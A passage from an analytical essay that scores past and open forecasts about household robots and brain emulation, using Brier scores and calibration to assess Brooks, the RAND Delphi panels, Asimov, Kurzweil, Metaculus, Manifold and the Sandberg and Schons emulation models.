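where pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to prediction i, and oᵢ is 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

Brooks's post gave no probabilities, so scoring it requires assuming how confident he was. He now counts four of his robot claims as right: the two lab demonstrations, the helper for the elderly and the delivery robot in use. If he had been 90% sure of each, their average score would be (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If he had been 99% sure, it would be 0.0001.

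Now suppose that an outside judge accepted a four-legged robot as the home-navigation demonstration, so that one of the four was wrong. At 90% the score becomes

(3 × 0.01 + 0.9²) / 4 = 0.21

and at 99% it becomes

(3 × 0.0001 + 0.99²) / 4 ≈ 0.245

| Assumed confidence | All four right | One of the four wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.245 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.25 |

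A more confident forecaster scores better when right and worse when wrong. A row of green dates doesn't reflect confidence, because it looks the same whether Brooks was 90% or 99% sure. It also doesn't help a reader decide how much to stake on the next date. A reader who trusts his forecast should risk up to $9 to win $1 if he is 90% sure, and up to $99 if he is 99% sure.

He had a chance to fix this in January 2018, when a reader involved with Metaculus asked under the post whether his dates meant 50% or some other number. The reader hoped to turn some of them into questions for other forecasters. Brooks replied that for most of them he was "100% sure" that the thing would not happen before the date. Taken literally, this means that each success adds 0 and each failure adds 1, so the Brier score is the share of predictions that fail. He has closed 24 no-earlier-than dates, including the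 early calls. If Waymo's San Francisco service were the only failure among them, he would score 1/24, or about 0.04, which is excellent. The dispute over Waymo therefore has little effect on his overall score.

He probably meant that he was very sure, which can be tested by checking his calibration. Events that a forecaster calls 90% likely should happen about nine times in ten. Someone who is 90% sure of each of 24 independent claims should expect two or three failures, and has only an 8% chance of getting all 24 right. So a nearly perfect record suggests that Brooks could have chosen later dates and still been right most of the time, which is roughly what he means by too optimistic. Confirming 99% confidence would require 299 successes without a failure, as with the dishwashing robot, and he made only 53 claims.

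The four robot claims are not independent either. Nobody is likely to deploy a delivery robot before showing one in a lab, so slow progress in one field can produce two green dates. It also matters how hard the claims were to predict. If most roboticists in 2018 would have given 95% to all four, their score would be 0.0025, and Brooks at 90% would have done worse than they did. If they would have given only 40%, their score would be 0.36, and he would have easily beaten them. Metaculus forecasts from 2018 would have shown which figure was closer. Without them, nobody can tell how much he knew that others didn't.

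### What deadlines add

A "by" date can fail in the direction that a no-earlier-than date can't. Together they form a window, and a window is much harder to hit. If a forecaster is 90% sure that a robot won't arrive before 2030 and 90% sure that it will arrive by 2040, the chance that it arrives within the window is

0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 80%

Brooks gave only five windows, and the results for the three that have closed are mixed:

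- He expected the next launch of people into orbit on a US rocket between 2019 and 2021, and SpaceX did it in 2020. But he also expected a second company to follow by 2022, and Boeing took until 2024.
- He expected tourist flights to the edge of space more than once a week, starting between 2022 and 2026. They won't have started by then, because Virgin Galactic is building new vehicles and Blue Origin has paused its flights for two years.
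- He expected AI's generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as having arrived in 2023.

The claim about the next big thing best illustrates the problem with self-judging. In January 2022, Brooks wrote that the candidates, including the transformer networks behind today's language models, all seemed to be derivatives of deep learning. If the field produced nothing else, he would "probably have to give myself a bad grade". Language models are deep learning, and his 2026 review describes them as using the same kind of network with many more layers, but he still gave himself a good grade. An outside judge who had read the 2022 review would probably have marked the prediction wrong, or at best doubtful.

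Brooks sometimes scores his own predictions strictly. He predicted that by 2025 people would be using a conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context and avoids repetitive patterns. In January 2026 he ruled that he had been too optimistic, because language models have no lasting memory of their own. A more lenient judge might have counted the prediction as correct, since ChatGPT could already save facts about a user from one conversation to the next. Brooks also wrote in January 2021 that nobody should blame Covid for a missed prediction, because a forecaster's job includes allowing for the unexpected.

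His summary overstates how well his spaceflight predictions did. In summer 2026 he said that unexpected events had guaranteed that two of his early predictions were correct. One was correct, since regular orbital tourist flights won't start before 2027. The other was that there would be weekly flights to the edge of space by 2026, and he admits a few paragraphs later that he got it wrong.

Replying to a comment in 2018, Brooks said he felt comfortable with all his predictions and worried only that he had used too many "by" dates. Readers would have learned more if he had used twice as many, because his missed deadlines show where he misjudged the pace, though the worry was sensible for protecting his record. His only deadline for household robots was the one for dexterous hands, and he attached "I hope!" to it.

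### Robot hands in 2036

Brooks published *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* in March 2025. One of the five is that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". It is the hardest to score, and it is bolder than most of his earlier predictions because investors are putting a lot of money into humanoid robots and several companies are working on hands.

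The prediction's period is unclear, because the list runs only to January 1, 2036, and Brooks says that none of its five predictions covers what happens afterwards. He sets no threshold for "pathetic", and has since added that dexterity may "improve markedly" and still be pathetic. The meaning of "humanoid" may also change, since he expects companies to keep using the word for machines with wheels, three arms or suction cups. When a reader asked him in 2018 to define a dexterous hand, he joked that he would know one when he shook hands with it.

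Brooks's reason for the prediction is more precise than its wording. He argues that companies are training robots with the wrong data and teaching them the wrong thing. Video shows where a hand goes but not how hard it presses or how the object pushes back. People use touch all the time, for example to find something they can't see or to hold several small objects while moving one of them. He thinks current training methods ignore these forces or try to cancel them out, so they treat the robot like a character in a video game.

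He contrasts hands with suction grippers. Once a robot has chosen where to place the suction cup, the suction and the soft plastic secure the object, so pictures may be enough to train it. A hand with fingers has to keep adjusting its grip. He also suspects that learning may be the wrong approach to dexterity altogether, but concedes that this part of the argument may be wrong.

The best reply from the robot-learning side is that robots can learn from touch as well as from cameras. A company can put touch sensors in the fingers, record the forces while a person guides the hand, and train on the recordings as it would on images. If robots with such sensors, like 1X's NEO, sell well, their makers could collect far more touch data than any laboratory has today. This answers the complaint about data fairly well, but only if the hands themselves are good enough.

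Jonathan Hurst, co-founder of the humanoid company Agility Robotics, doubts that they are. In an email that Brooks published with his January 2026 review, he wrote that no existing robot hand is even physically capable of human-like dexterity. But he also reported that Agility's robot, Digit, had moved more than 140,000 warehouse containers with simple grippers, and he corrected Brooks by noting that Digit can get up after a fall and recharge itself. Brooks could therefore be right about hands and still underestimate what robots can do without good ones.

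He has the stronger case on the hands themselves, because data can improve in months, while widely used grippers had, by his account, hardly changed in the 40 years before 2018. But a bettor would need a version that somebody else could judge. One possibility is:

- Robots. The test covers any two-armed robot that its maker sells or leases as a humanoid on January 1, 2036, with legs or wheels.
- Tasks. Each robot must find a key in a full bag by feel, pick up five coins and feed them into a slot with the same hand, button a shirt, tie a shoelace, peel a boiled egg, and take one pill from a childproof bottle.
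- Conditions. An independent laboratory buys or rents the robots, uses objects that the makers haven't seen, and allows no human help. Each robot makes 50 attempts at each task.
- Measure. The score for each task is the robot's number of successes per hour divided by the median adult's.
- Result. Brooks is right if every robot scores below 25% on at least four of the six tasks.

The measure combines speed and reliability. If an adult can button 60 shirts in an hour, a robot that takes three minutes per shirt and fails a third of the time manages about 13, or 22%. That is below the 25% line, so it still counts as "pathetic". The line is arbitrary, and Brooks might prefer another, but he would have to choose it now. The laboratory obtains the robots itself, so companies can't prevent the test by declining to take part, and Brooks can't win by default.

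He should also give a probability. At 80%, he would score 0.04 if he was right and 0.64 if he was wrong. Running the same test every year from 2028, with a new probability each time, would produce eight more scores before the final one and show whether he changed his mind as the hands improved.

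## Checking past forecasts that have come due

Brooks's oldest forecasts date only from 2018. Other people put dates on household robots more than 50 years earlier, and nearly all of those dates have passed. Those forecasts are still hard to score because the result depends heavily on what the forecasters meant, which most of them left unclear.

### Household slaves

In 1963 the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, began asking experts to predict when developments in science, population, automation, space, war and weapons would happen. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes the results. Of the roughly 150 people approached, 82 answered at least once, including the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke.

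They used the Delphi method, which keeps the experts apart so that a persuasive or famous colleague can't sway the others. It took four questionnaires, about two months apart:

1. The members of each panel named developments they thought possible within 50 years.
2. For each development, they spread 100 percentage points over a series of future periods. From these the organisers worked out the year by which each member gave it a 50% chance.
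3. The organisers reported where the group agreed and asked anyone who disagreed for reasons.
4. Members read the minority's reasons and answered again.

One of the automation panel's items was "widespread use of robot services", with refuse collection, "household slaves" and sewer inspection as examples. Its median date lies from 1979 to 1990, because Gordon and Helmer listed the items in order of their median dates. Automatic decision-making by managers, four places earlier, has a median of 1979, and a machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests, two places later, has a median of 1990.

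The panel also considered a law to protect household and service jobs from automation. It ranked last of ten possible responses to unemployment because the members thought it would be ineffective, undesirable and unlikely. The law turned out not to be needed, since hardly any home had a robot of any kind in 1990, and 1X's NEO robot still needs a human operator for many chores in 2026.

Missing a median date is not much of a mistake in itself, since the forecaster gave the event only a 50% chance by then. The Brier score for that miss is 0.25. But Gordon and Helmer also asked for the year by which members were 90% confident, and found that it was typically 1.8 times as far away as the 50% year. For robot services, that would put it between

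1964 + 1.8 × 15 = 1991

and

1964 + 1.8 × 26 ≈ 2011

If the item means robots that do the housework, a typical member would have been 90% sure of something that still hasn't happened, which scores 0.81. The 1.8 is an average over many items, so the true figure for this one could differ, but only a very different figure would make the forecast a good one.

The panel's membership also changed a lot between rounds. Its members returned 10, 10, 15 and 19 questionnaires in the four rounds. Based on the participation figures, 26 people took part at some point, but only four answered every round and 11 answered just once.

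This makes it hard to tell what the method achieved. The range covering the middle half of the automation panel's answers typically narrowed to 73% of its original width over the rounds. That could mean that members learned from each other's reasons, or that newcomers happened to agree. *Delphi Critique*, a book-length attack on the method, offers a third explanation, that the feedback pushes people towards the group's answer without persuading them. Gordon and Helmer replied to similar worries that ordinary meetings of experts suffer more from the same faults. They may be right, but agreement alone doesn't show that the forecasts were accurate.

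### One forecast, two verdicts

The members of the automation panel may have been predicting dates for different things. In the second questionnaire, the item read only "robot services", with examples, and the organisers added "widespread use" later. One member could have pictured a machine in a sewer and another a robot maid in every kitchen. Gordon and Helmer conceded that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous, and that they had sometimes asked for the exact date of a gradual change.

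The organisers saw how much wording could matter in the forecast about the IQ machine. In the third round, the panel's median was 1995, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025. The organisers then explained that to "comprehend" a test meant only being able to answer its printed questions. The median moved to 1990, and the middle half narrowed to 1984–2000. The organisers never clarified the robot services forecast in this way, so a judge today has to decide what its wording means.

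| Point to settle | Strict reading | Generous reading |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | robots do all three jobs | robots do any of them |
| Household slave | does several chores | a robot vacuum is enough |
| Widespread | normal in most homes | millions sold |
| Deadline | 1990 at the latest | any year up to now |
| Verdict | wrong, and still wrong in 2026 | right |

The generous reading has some basis, since the company Brooks co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. But robot vacuums became common only in the 2000s, so if 1990 counts as the deadline, the forecast fails even on the loosest definition of a household slave.

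RAND's own retrospective, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), mostly leaves out the dates. It counts artificial organs, oral contraceptives, automated translators and jobs lost to robots among the predictions that came true, and does not mention the household slaves. The science panel's median for automated translators was between 1971 and 1975, but good ones reached the public decades later. The forecast counts as a success if the question is whether the panel had sensible ideas about the future, but it was no help to someone deciding in 1965 whether to train as a translator.

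In the chapters that sum up the forecasts, the organisers, Gordon and Helmer, put "many menial robot services" in the world of 2000 but mention household robots only in the chapter on 2100. A defender of the panel could argue from this that the household robot forecast isn't due for another 74 years. A judge should probably reject that argument, because the panel members answered the item and the organisers wrote the chapters afterwards. The chapters do suggest that the organisers didn't quite believe there would be household robots by 1990.

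### Why the dates missed

The space panel did very well on projects that governments were already funding. Its median for a crewed Moon landing fell between 1968 and 1970, and Apollo 11 landed in 1969. Gordon and Helmer noted at the time that the near-term space dates were unusually precise because the experts knew the official timetable. The panel did badly beyond that timetable. The study's picture of 1984 includes a permanent lunar base and crewed flights past Mars and Venus, none of which has happened as of 2026. Rockets had already taken people to the Moon, so the experts' larger mistake was to assume that governments would keep spending as they had in 1964.

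The forecasters misjudged how far a demonstration of machine translation was from a usable product. IBM was translating Russian into English by computer at the 1964 World's Fair in New York, so expecting a usable machine within about ten years must have seemed cautious. The demonstration left out most of what makes translation hard, such as words whose meaning depends on the rest of the page.

In 1964, household robots had neither a funded timetable nor a convincing demonstration. Nobody could build a machine that recognised a cup in a cluttered sink, and the panel had no way to know how long that would take. By Brooks's rule that undemonstrated technologies are a very long way off, the panel should have forecast household robots for a much later date.

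The successes fit his rule too. According to one entry in the science panel's last questionnaire, plastic tubes, heart valves and electronic pacemakers were already in use, and women in the United States had been taking contraceptive pills since 1960. Predicting more of both was reasonable but didn't take much foresight.

The panel also expected robotic household slaves to arrive before the IQ machine, or at best in the same year. Language models can now read and answer printed test questions, while no robot can run a household. The experts had the order backwards, presumably because they thought housework was simple and IQ tests were hard.

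Not every error was optimistic. The population panel expected growth to slow sooner than it did, and forecast eight billion people by about 2100. Bauman found that the population had already reached 7.8 billion in 2020, some 80 years earlier.

### The housemaid at the fair

Asimov made a much better robot forecast in the same year. In an essay dated August 16, 1964, he imagined a visit to a World's Fair in 2014. He predicted that robots would "neither be common nor very good" by then, but that they would exist. IBM might exhibit a "large, clumsy, slow-moving" robot housemaid that could tidy, clean and work household appliances. The Dish reprinted the essay in *No Flying Cars Yet* on January 1, 2014.

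The first part was right, though it was fairly safe to predict that robots would be neither common nor good. The prediction was bolder in 1964 than it seems now, because other RAND respondents then expected robot servants within a generation. Taking the median of a panel discards a view like his unless he can persuade the others. Gordon and Helmer accepted that their procedure had given people with minority opinions too little chance to persuade the rest.

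Asimov's robot housemaid is harder to score. Gizmodo's *Asimov's 2014 Predictions Were Shockingly Conservative* treats it as an example of how "wildly optimistic" the early 1960s were. That seems a little harsh, because Asimov wrote only that IBM "may" have one as a prize exhibit. New York held no World's Fair in 2014, so nobody can check that prediction. His description fits the humanoid robots of 2026 rather well.

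Other forecasters of the period were less careful. Time's *The Futurists*, an essay on life in A.D. 2000, reports that experts at the Stanford Research Institute pictured mechanical arms cooking and serving meals. Household robots would wash dishes, take out the garbage, vacuum, clean windows and cut the grass. The essay cites a computer-controlled arm from Edward Fredkin's company that could "see" a ball as evidence of progress.

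That forecast was wrong for nearly every home in 2000. Today separate machines vacuum floors and mow lawns, and a few others clean windows, so a generous judge could count three of the five chores as done. But none of these machines can do another's job, and the experts had imagined programmable robots that could do all five. Engineers automated the easier chores by building a different machine for each, much as the reader of the 2022 dishwashing clause feared.

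In 1975 one forecaster predicted that a household robot would sell for about $25,000 to a million large houses, because a domestic worker cost more. The price might later fall to $10,000, which would let the robot compete with a second car. The forecaster expected the market to exceed a trillion dollars over 30 years, which was far too high. If all 55 million cleaning robots had cost $500 each, the total would be $27.5 billion.

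The predicted price was surprisingly pessimistic, since $25,000 in 1975 is roughly $150,000 today and NEO sells for about $20,000. A 1988 essay in the *Los Angeles Times*, based on the predictions of 30 futurologists, came closer. It described a Los Angeles family of 2013 with a robot dog and two robots that cleaned, cooked and washed clothes, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Technology 2013 as Predicted in 1962 and 1988*. The robots cost about $5,000 each, or some $14,000 in today's money. A household can now buy a robot for something close to that price, 13 years late, but still not one with the household skills the essay described.

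Wrong forecasts in these essays should get a lighter penalty than the RAND panel's. The magazines chose the date, such as the year 2000 or 25 years ahead, and the experts only described what life might be like then. They might have given a robot cook a 10% chance and mentioned it because it was vivid. The RAND members chose their own dates and had several rounds to change them.

### Thirty-four judges for one book

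Ray Kurzweil published a far longer set of predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999, covering 2009, 2019 and later years separately. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines this set as one of five famous AI predictions. Stuart Armstrong later broke the predictions for 2019 into 105 statements and asked volunteers to grade them.

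Of 46 people who signed up, 34 sent in ratings and 24 of those rated everything, which gave 3,078 ratings in all, or about 29 for each statement. The scale ran from 1 for true to 5 for false, with 3 for "cannot decide". The ratings came out as follows:

| Rating | Share |
|---|---|
| True | 12% |
| Weakly true | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 10% |
| Weakly false | 15% |
| False | 50% |

That is a poor result. His predictions for 2009 did much better, and an earlier group of assessors judged about half of them right and half wrong. He made both sets in the same book, so the extra ten years probably account for much of the difference.

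Having many judges makes it possible to measure how much a verdict depends on the judge. Armstrong calculated the standard deviation of the ratings for each statement. If everyone agrees, it is 0. If half the judges answer 1 and half answer 5, the average rating is 3, which looks like a shrug, but the standard deviation is

√[½ × (1 − 3)² + ½ × (5 − 3)²] = 2

Disagreement averaged 0.97 over the 105 statements, so the judges mostly agreed on the direction but not on the strength. They disagreed most, at 1.7, about whether computers were so common by 2019 that not having one was rarely a problem for students. Some judges were presumably thinking of American universities and others of the whole world. The RAND item on robot services would probably have divided them in the same way.

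They agreed unanimously on only five statements, rating all five false. Most of these were about virtual reality, including phone calls with three-dimensional images and a fully convincing sense of touch. The statement with the best score predicted that a human underclass would still be an issue. Armstrong defended it, arguing that many people in 1999 expected utopian changes. That may be true, but a forecaster could raise his score by listing enough persistent social problems, without knowing anything about technology.

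Even the present tense can make a forecast ambiguous. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, which covers his predictions for 2009, pointed out that "X is Y" could mean always, usually, or at least once. "Robots wash the dishes" would be false on the first reading but already true on the last, because Figure has filmed a robot loading a dishwasher.

Splitting the text into statements also affects the score. Suppose a passage makes three independent claims, each with a 60% chance of being right. A judge who scores them separately will on average mark 60% correct. A judge who requires all three to be right will pass the passage only 0.6³, or about 22%, of the time. One reader who required every part to be right gave Kurzweil 10% to 20%, while Armstrong's more lenient marking had given him over 50%. Strict scoring is reasonable if the parts are supposed to support one another, but separate marks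 are fairer for a list of unrelated gadgets.

But cutting a forecast into separate statements can also destroy its meaning. In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, the call for volunteers, prediction 85 starts with "The issue is complicated by" and then turns to employees' learning. A commenter asked what Kurzweil was talking about. Averaging the judges' scores won't help if they can't understand the statement.

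Some of Kurzweil's readers think he is basically right but early. One gave a 15% chance that his predictions for 2019 will mostly fit 2029, ten years late, and a 25% chance that things will take twice as long as he expects, which would move the date to 2039. Armstrong expected no such regular pattern. He also noticed that many of the predictions will stay true once they come true. Kurzweil's score should therefore rise with every later check, even if he had no special insight into the pace of change.

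Kurzweil's own reason for studying technological change is a strong argument against excusing the delay. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he began because he saw that businesses often build what they intended but bring it to market at the wrong time. A household-robot company that went bankrupt in 2005 would gain little if its forecast came true in 2035.

A forecast that comes true late may do so for an unexpected reason. In 2019 it was false that most meetings, and most contact between teachers and students, took place remotely. A few months later, a commenter thought the pandemic had made both true. Armstrong had told his volunteers to judge the forecasts by conditions in 2019 and ignore the current situation. The technology had been ready for years, but people's willingness to use it had changed.

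### Forecasts about the brain

Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 also cover the first stages of brain emulation. He expected "significant progress" in reverse engineering the human brain through scanning, and thought researchers would be starting to understand the brain's algorithms and using them to design artificial neural networks.

"Significant progress" is nearly impossible to refute, and scanners and microscopes certainly improved between 1999 and 2019. But a judge who reads "reverse engineering" strictly would want a working account of how some scanned human circuit computes, which scans alone could not provide. Even the roundworm's wiring diagram, by then 33 years old, had not been enough to explain how its circuits compute.

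Kurzweil predicted the importance of neural networks more accurately than how engineers would build them. He expected the standard method to resemble evolution, with connections competing to survive, as he thought they did in the growing brain. In 2019, engineers typically calculated how each connection contributed to the network's error and adjusted the connection slightly. This method doesn't require a brain scan or an imitation of evolution.

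Volunteers answered "cannot decide" most often about his statement that by 2019 people would fully recognise that the brain has many specialised regions, each with its own pattern of connections. A commenter objected that this was obvious long before 1999, since anatomists in antiquity already distinguished the cerebrum from the cerebellum. The 1-to-5 scale had no option for a statement that was true but not a prediction, so the volunteers had to choose between rewarding and penalising it.

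Two of the RAND panels estimated when a direct link between a brain and a computer would extend a person's intelligence, though the RAND experts didn't forecast emulation. The automation panel's median was 2010 and the science panel's was 2020. Experimental implants now allow some paralysed people to move a cursor or produce speech, but they restore an ability instead of extending intelligence. Both medians would be wrong under strict scoring, though a lenient judge could argue that the link itself exists.

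The experts agreed much less than the medians suggest. The middle half of the automation panel's answers ran from 1985 to 2600, and the science panel's from 1990 to "never", so a quarter of the scientists might have accepted a bet that it would never happen. With answers spread over 600 years, a median of 2010 deserves little credit or blame. The household item probably had a much tighter range. Gordon and Helmer found that the middle half usually ran from two thirds to five thirds of the time to the median date, which for a median of 1990 means 1981 to 2007.

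Bauman discusses a third brain forecast, education by recording information directly on the brain, and cites an experiment in which Pentagon researchers implanted information in mice. The science panel's median date for this forecast was 2600, which is 574 years away.

### The size of the errors

One way to compare these misses is to divide the time that has passed since each forecast by the time the forecaster allowed.

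| Forecast | Made | Due | Time passed ÷ time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household slaves, RAND | 1964 | 1979–1990 | at least 2.4–4.1 |
| Permanent lunar base, RAND | 1964 | 1984 | at least 3.1 |
| Brain linked to computer, RAND | 1964 | 2010 or 2020 | at least 1.1–1.3 |
| Trillion-dollar robot market | 1975 | 2005 | at least 1.7 |
| Family with two robots | 1988 | 2013 | at least 1.5 |
| Eight billion people, RAND | 1964 | 2100 | 0.4 |

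None of the predicted robots exists yet, so each ratio in the robot rows is a minimum that grows every year. The rows don't show that forecasters improved between 1964 and 1988, because the older forecasts have had longer to go wrong. The 1988 essay can't score worse than 1.5 until 2027.

The sample is also biased. People revisit old forecasts because they are funny, and a sober prediction that robots would stay rare is less interesting to write about on its anniversary. People still read Asimov's forecast because he was famous and the rest of his essay is entertaining. A fairer test scores every forecast on a list.

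In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they considered "very likely" before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel of technologists and futurists rate all 100, and they judged fewer than half to be both good and on time. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that later reviewed the record of long-range forecasts, thought the method sound enough not to repeat the work.

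"Very likely" has no fixed meaning, but suppose it meant 90% and that 45 of the 100 came true. The Brier score would be

(45 × 0.01 + 55 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.45

That is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to every question. Kahn and Wiener clearly knew which technologies were worth discussing, and 45 successes out of 100 specific innovations is respectable, but they were wrong to call the innovations very likely.

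*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, 2013) tested whether nine features of forecasts affected their accuracy. Only two made a statistically significant difference: forecasts over shorter periods were more accurate, and so were those that used quantitative methods instead of judgment. The household-robot forecasts had neither advantage, since they looked at least 15 years ahead and relied on what experts could imagine. In 1964, nobody was recording data on how well robots did household tasks.

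## Weighing forecasts that are still open

Nobody publishes a regular measure of how well robots do housework, so forecasters still have little data to extrapolate. But they now at least give probabilities and revise them in public. Metaculus gives a range around each median date, with a 25% chance that the event happens before the range and a 25% chance that it happens after it.

| Event | Date of reading | Forecasters | Median | Range |
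|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable, general household robot | November 2025 | 53 | August 2032 | April 2029 to June 2038 |
| Tesla's robots available to US consumers | October 2025 | 161 | May 2029 | July 2027 to June 2033 |
| Robot on sale that changes diapers | October 2024 | 17 | June 2040 | May 2033 to December 2060 |
| Human brain emulated in full | October 2025 | 173 | November 2073 | January 2042 to 2207 |

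All of these forecasts predate September 2026, when Figure put its robots to work in 30 rented homes, which may have moved the robot dates earlier. In the 13 months to November 2025, the median forecast for the diaper robot moved 13 months later, to July 2041. With 18 forecasters, one person changing their mind could account for that shift.

On Manifold, *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* before 2030 stood at 67% in January 2025, with 560 traders. It fell to 52% in July and 49% on December 16, with 640 traders. Part of the fall is due to the deadline getting closer. If the robot has the same chance of arriving in each year, a 67% chance over five years means about 20% a year, or 59% over the last four. The other ten points suggest that traders became more pessimistic, even though Figure and 1X both presented new humanoids that October.

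The Metaculus range implies a chance of only around 30% before 2030, which seemed better supported at the time. Epoch AI found that robots typically work 3 to 10 times slower than people, while Manifold's question allows a robot to be up to 5 times slower. Epoch AI also found that few demonstrations showed a robot coping with new surroundings.

Simple arithmetic makes some forecasts look odd. Twenty-three Metaculus forecasters expected companies to sell 3.47 million humanoids for domestic tasks before 2031. *The $15 billion bet* (Buntz, 2025) reports that Bank of America predicted 18,000 humanoid shipments for all purposes in 2025. For total sales to reach 3.47 million from that starting point, annual shipments would have to grow about 2.6-fold every year through 2030, and every robot would have to go to a home.

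The emulation forecast comes from Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019). Its range spans 165 years, so the median is only a rough guide. Manifold's forecasts are earlier, but hardly anyone trades on them. By February 2026, six traders had set the prices in Manifold's *Before what year will a human brain (mind) be successfully uploaded*, which gave a 52% chance by 2050. The Metaculus range implies about a 31% chance by then, even though its question is about emulating any human brain, which should be easier than uploading a particular person. Manifold's prices rest on so few traders and a few hundred units of play money that they should get little weight against the 173 forecasters on Metaculus.

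### Sandberg's simulation

The platforms don't show how their users arrived at a date. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, set out every step of an estimate, so readers can change the parts they doubt. A Monte Carlo model repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs. Each run of this one goes as follows:

1. Choose the level of detail that an emulation needs. The choices centre on the detailed electrical behaviour of neurons, and some go down to individual molecules. The level determines how much computing power the emulation requires.
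2. Choose a computing budget from $1 million to $1 billion. A budget of $1–10 million is as likely as one of $100 million to $1 billion.
3. Draw a curve for the future price of computing, fitted to a random sample of past prices. The hardware is ready in the year when the budget buys enough power.
4. Choose a year within the next 30 when serious work on scanning whole brains begins.
5. Add a delay for scanning, typically about ten years.
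6. Add a separate delay to the same starting year for the neuroscience that turns a scan into a working model. This delay is much more uncertain, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

An emulation needs all three, so it arrives with the last of them:

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

If the hardware is ready in 2058, scanning in 2041 and neuroscience in 2049, the run gives 2058. Faster scanning would make no difference.

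Sandberg ran the model 100,000 times and got a median date of 2064 for whole-brain emulation, with half the dates between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4% fell before 2040. Hardware arrived last in 56% of the runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

Those dates leave out the 20% of runs in which computing never became cheap enough. If we count them as failures, the model reaches a 50% chance only when 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5% of the successful runs have reached emulation, or around 2072. Sandberg warns against reading the 20% as a serious estimate of whether emulation is possible.

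The forecast depends most on the assumed shape of the computing curve. In his main version, the curve eventually levels off because physics limits computers. When he used a plain exponential instead, the median moved to 2115, because that curve follows the slow long-term trend and misses the speed-up after 2000. With older price data and a curve that levels off, the median was 2059, but hardware fell short in 51% of the runs. Emulation therefore has slightly less than an even chance of ever happening in the version with the earliest median. The main version's 27-year range is clearly too narrow if changing one curve can move the median by 51 years.

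Hardware now looks like the smaller problem. Schons estimates in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a human-scale simulation with the simplest neurons would need about 20,000 graphics processors. At roughly $30,000 each, they would cost $600 million. That is within Sandberg's budget, though his typical run assumes more detailed neurons. Since runs limited by scanning or neuroscience tend to finish earlier, cheap hardware should make the median date earlier. But the forecast would then depend mostly on the neuroscience delay, which Sandberg considered the hardest part to estimate. Nobody will know which past projects were comparable until the work is nearly finished. Sandberg says the inputs are his own guesses.

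The model is more useful for judging how much warning people would get. If hardware arrives last, working emulations of small animals should come years before a human one. If neuroscience arrives last, the breakthrough could come suddenly, after decades of little apparent progress.

### Reasoning from costs

Sandberg did not estimate the cost of scanning, but Zanichelli and colleagues treat the cost of mapping each neuron as a main obstacle. Schons, who led their project, extends this reasoning to forecast dates for a mouse brain and a human brain.

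In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research funder, estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million. Checking the traced neurons by hand would cost another $7–21 billion, or $100 to $300 for each of 70 million neurons. For a map of a whole brain to cost about $1 billion, the price per neuron would have to fall to around $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human. Schons recalls that brain emulation seemed absurd to him at the time of the 2023 estimate.

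Past progress is much too slow for that. The price fell from $16,500 per neuron in 1986 to about $100 in 2025, and

(100 / 16,500)^(1/39) ≈ 0.88

so it dropped about 12% a year. At that rate it would reach $1 around 2060 and one cent around 2095. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* shows it heading towards $1 by 2030, which would take a fall of 60% a year.

There is good reason to expect the trend to break. Google's PATHFINDER software cuts human checking by a factor of about 80, according to Schons, and checking made up at least 95% of Wellcome's estimate. Dividing $7–21 billion by 80 gives $88–263 million. The research organisation E11 Bio is also labelling each neuron with its own combination of proteins, so that software can tell neighbours apart by colour. Schons now expects a first mouse map to cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

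The weaker part of the argument concerns brain activity. Researchers can record about a million mouse neurons 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second. Schons puts the requirement at 14 billion for a whole mouse brain and 17.2 trillion for a human one. Recording capacity has grown roughly fivefold per decade, so the mouse would take

ln(14 billion / 20 million) / ln 5 ≈ 4.1 decades

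and the human about 8.5, which means the mid-2060s and about 2110. Even that assumes the growth continues, while in his guide to the report Schons suggests that whole-brain recording in mice may have to wait until late this century, if it happens at all.

He proposes to get around this by working out what neurons do from their structure and molecules, which researchers can study in dead tissue. He calls the approach speculative, and his dates depend on it. Under optimistic assumptions, and if someone first emulates a brain with fewer than a million neurons, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion. A human one would follow by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He adds that costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse emulation could arrive ten years later and the human one 20 to 50 years later.

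So the late 2040s is an optimistic date, and Schons gives no probability for it. His date is also for a generic brain, pieced together from data on many individuals. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* broadly accepts his dates but argues that they describe a brain with frozen connections, which could not learn or form new memories. According to its summary, such estimates generally mean simulating a brain for a few seconds.

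The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) gives similar dates: three to eight years for emulations of a fly and a zebrafish, and a few decades for a human. The article adds little independent support because it describes the same report, and one of the report's authors works at the institute.

### A survey of neuroscientists

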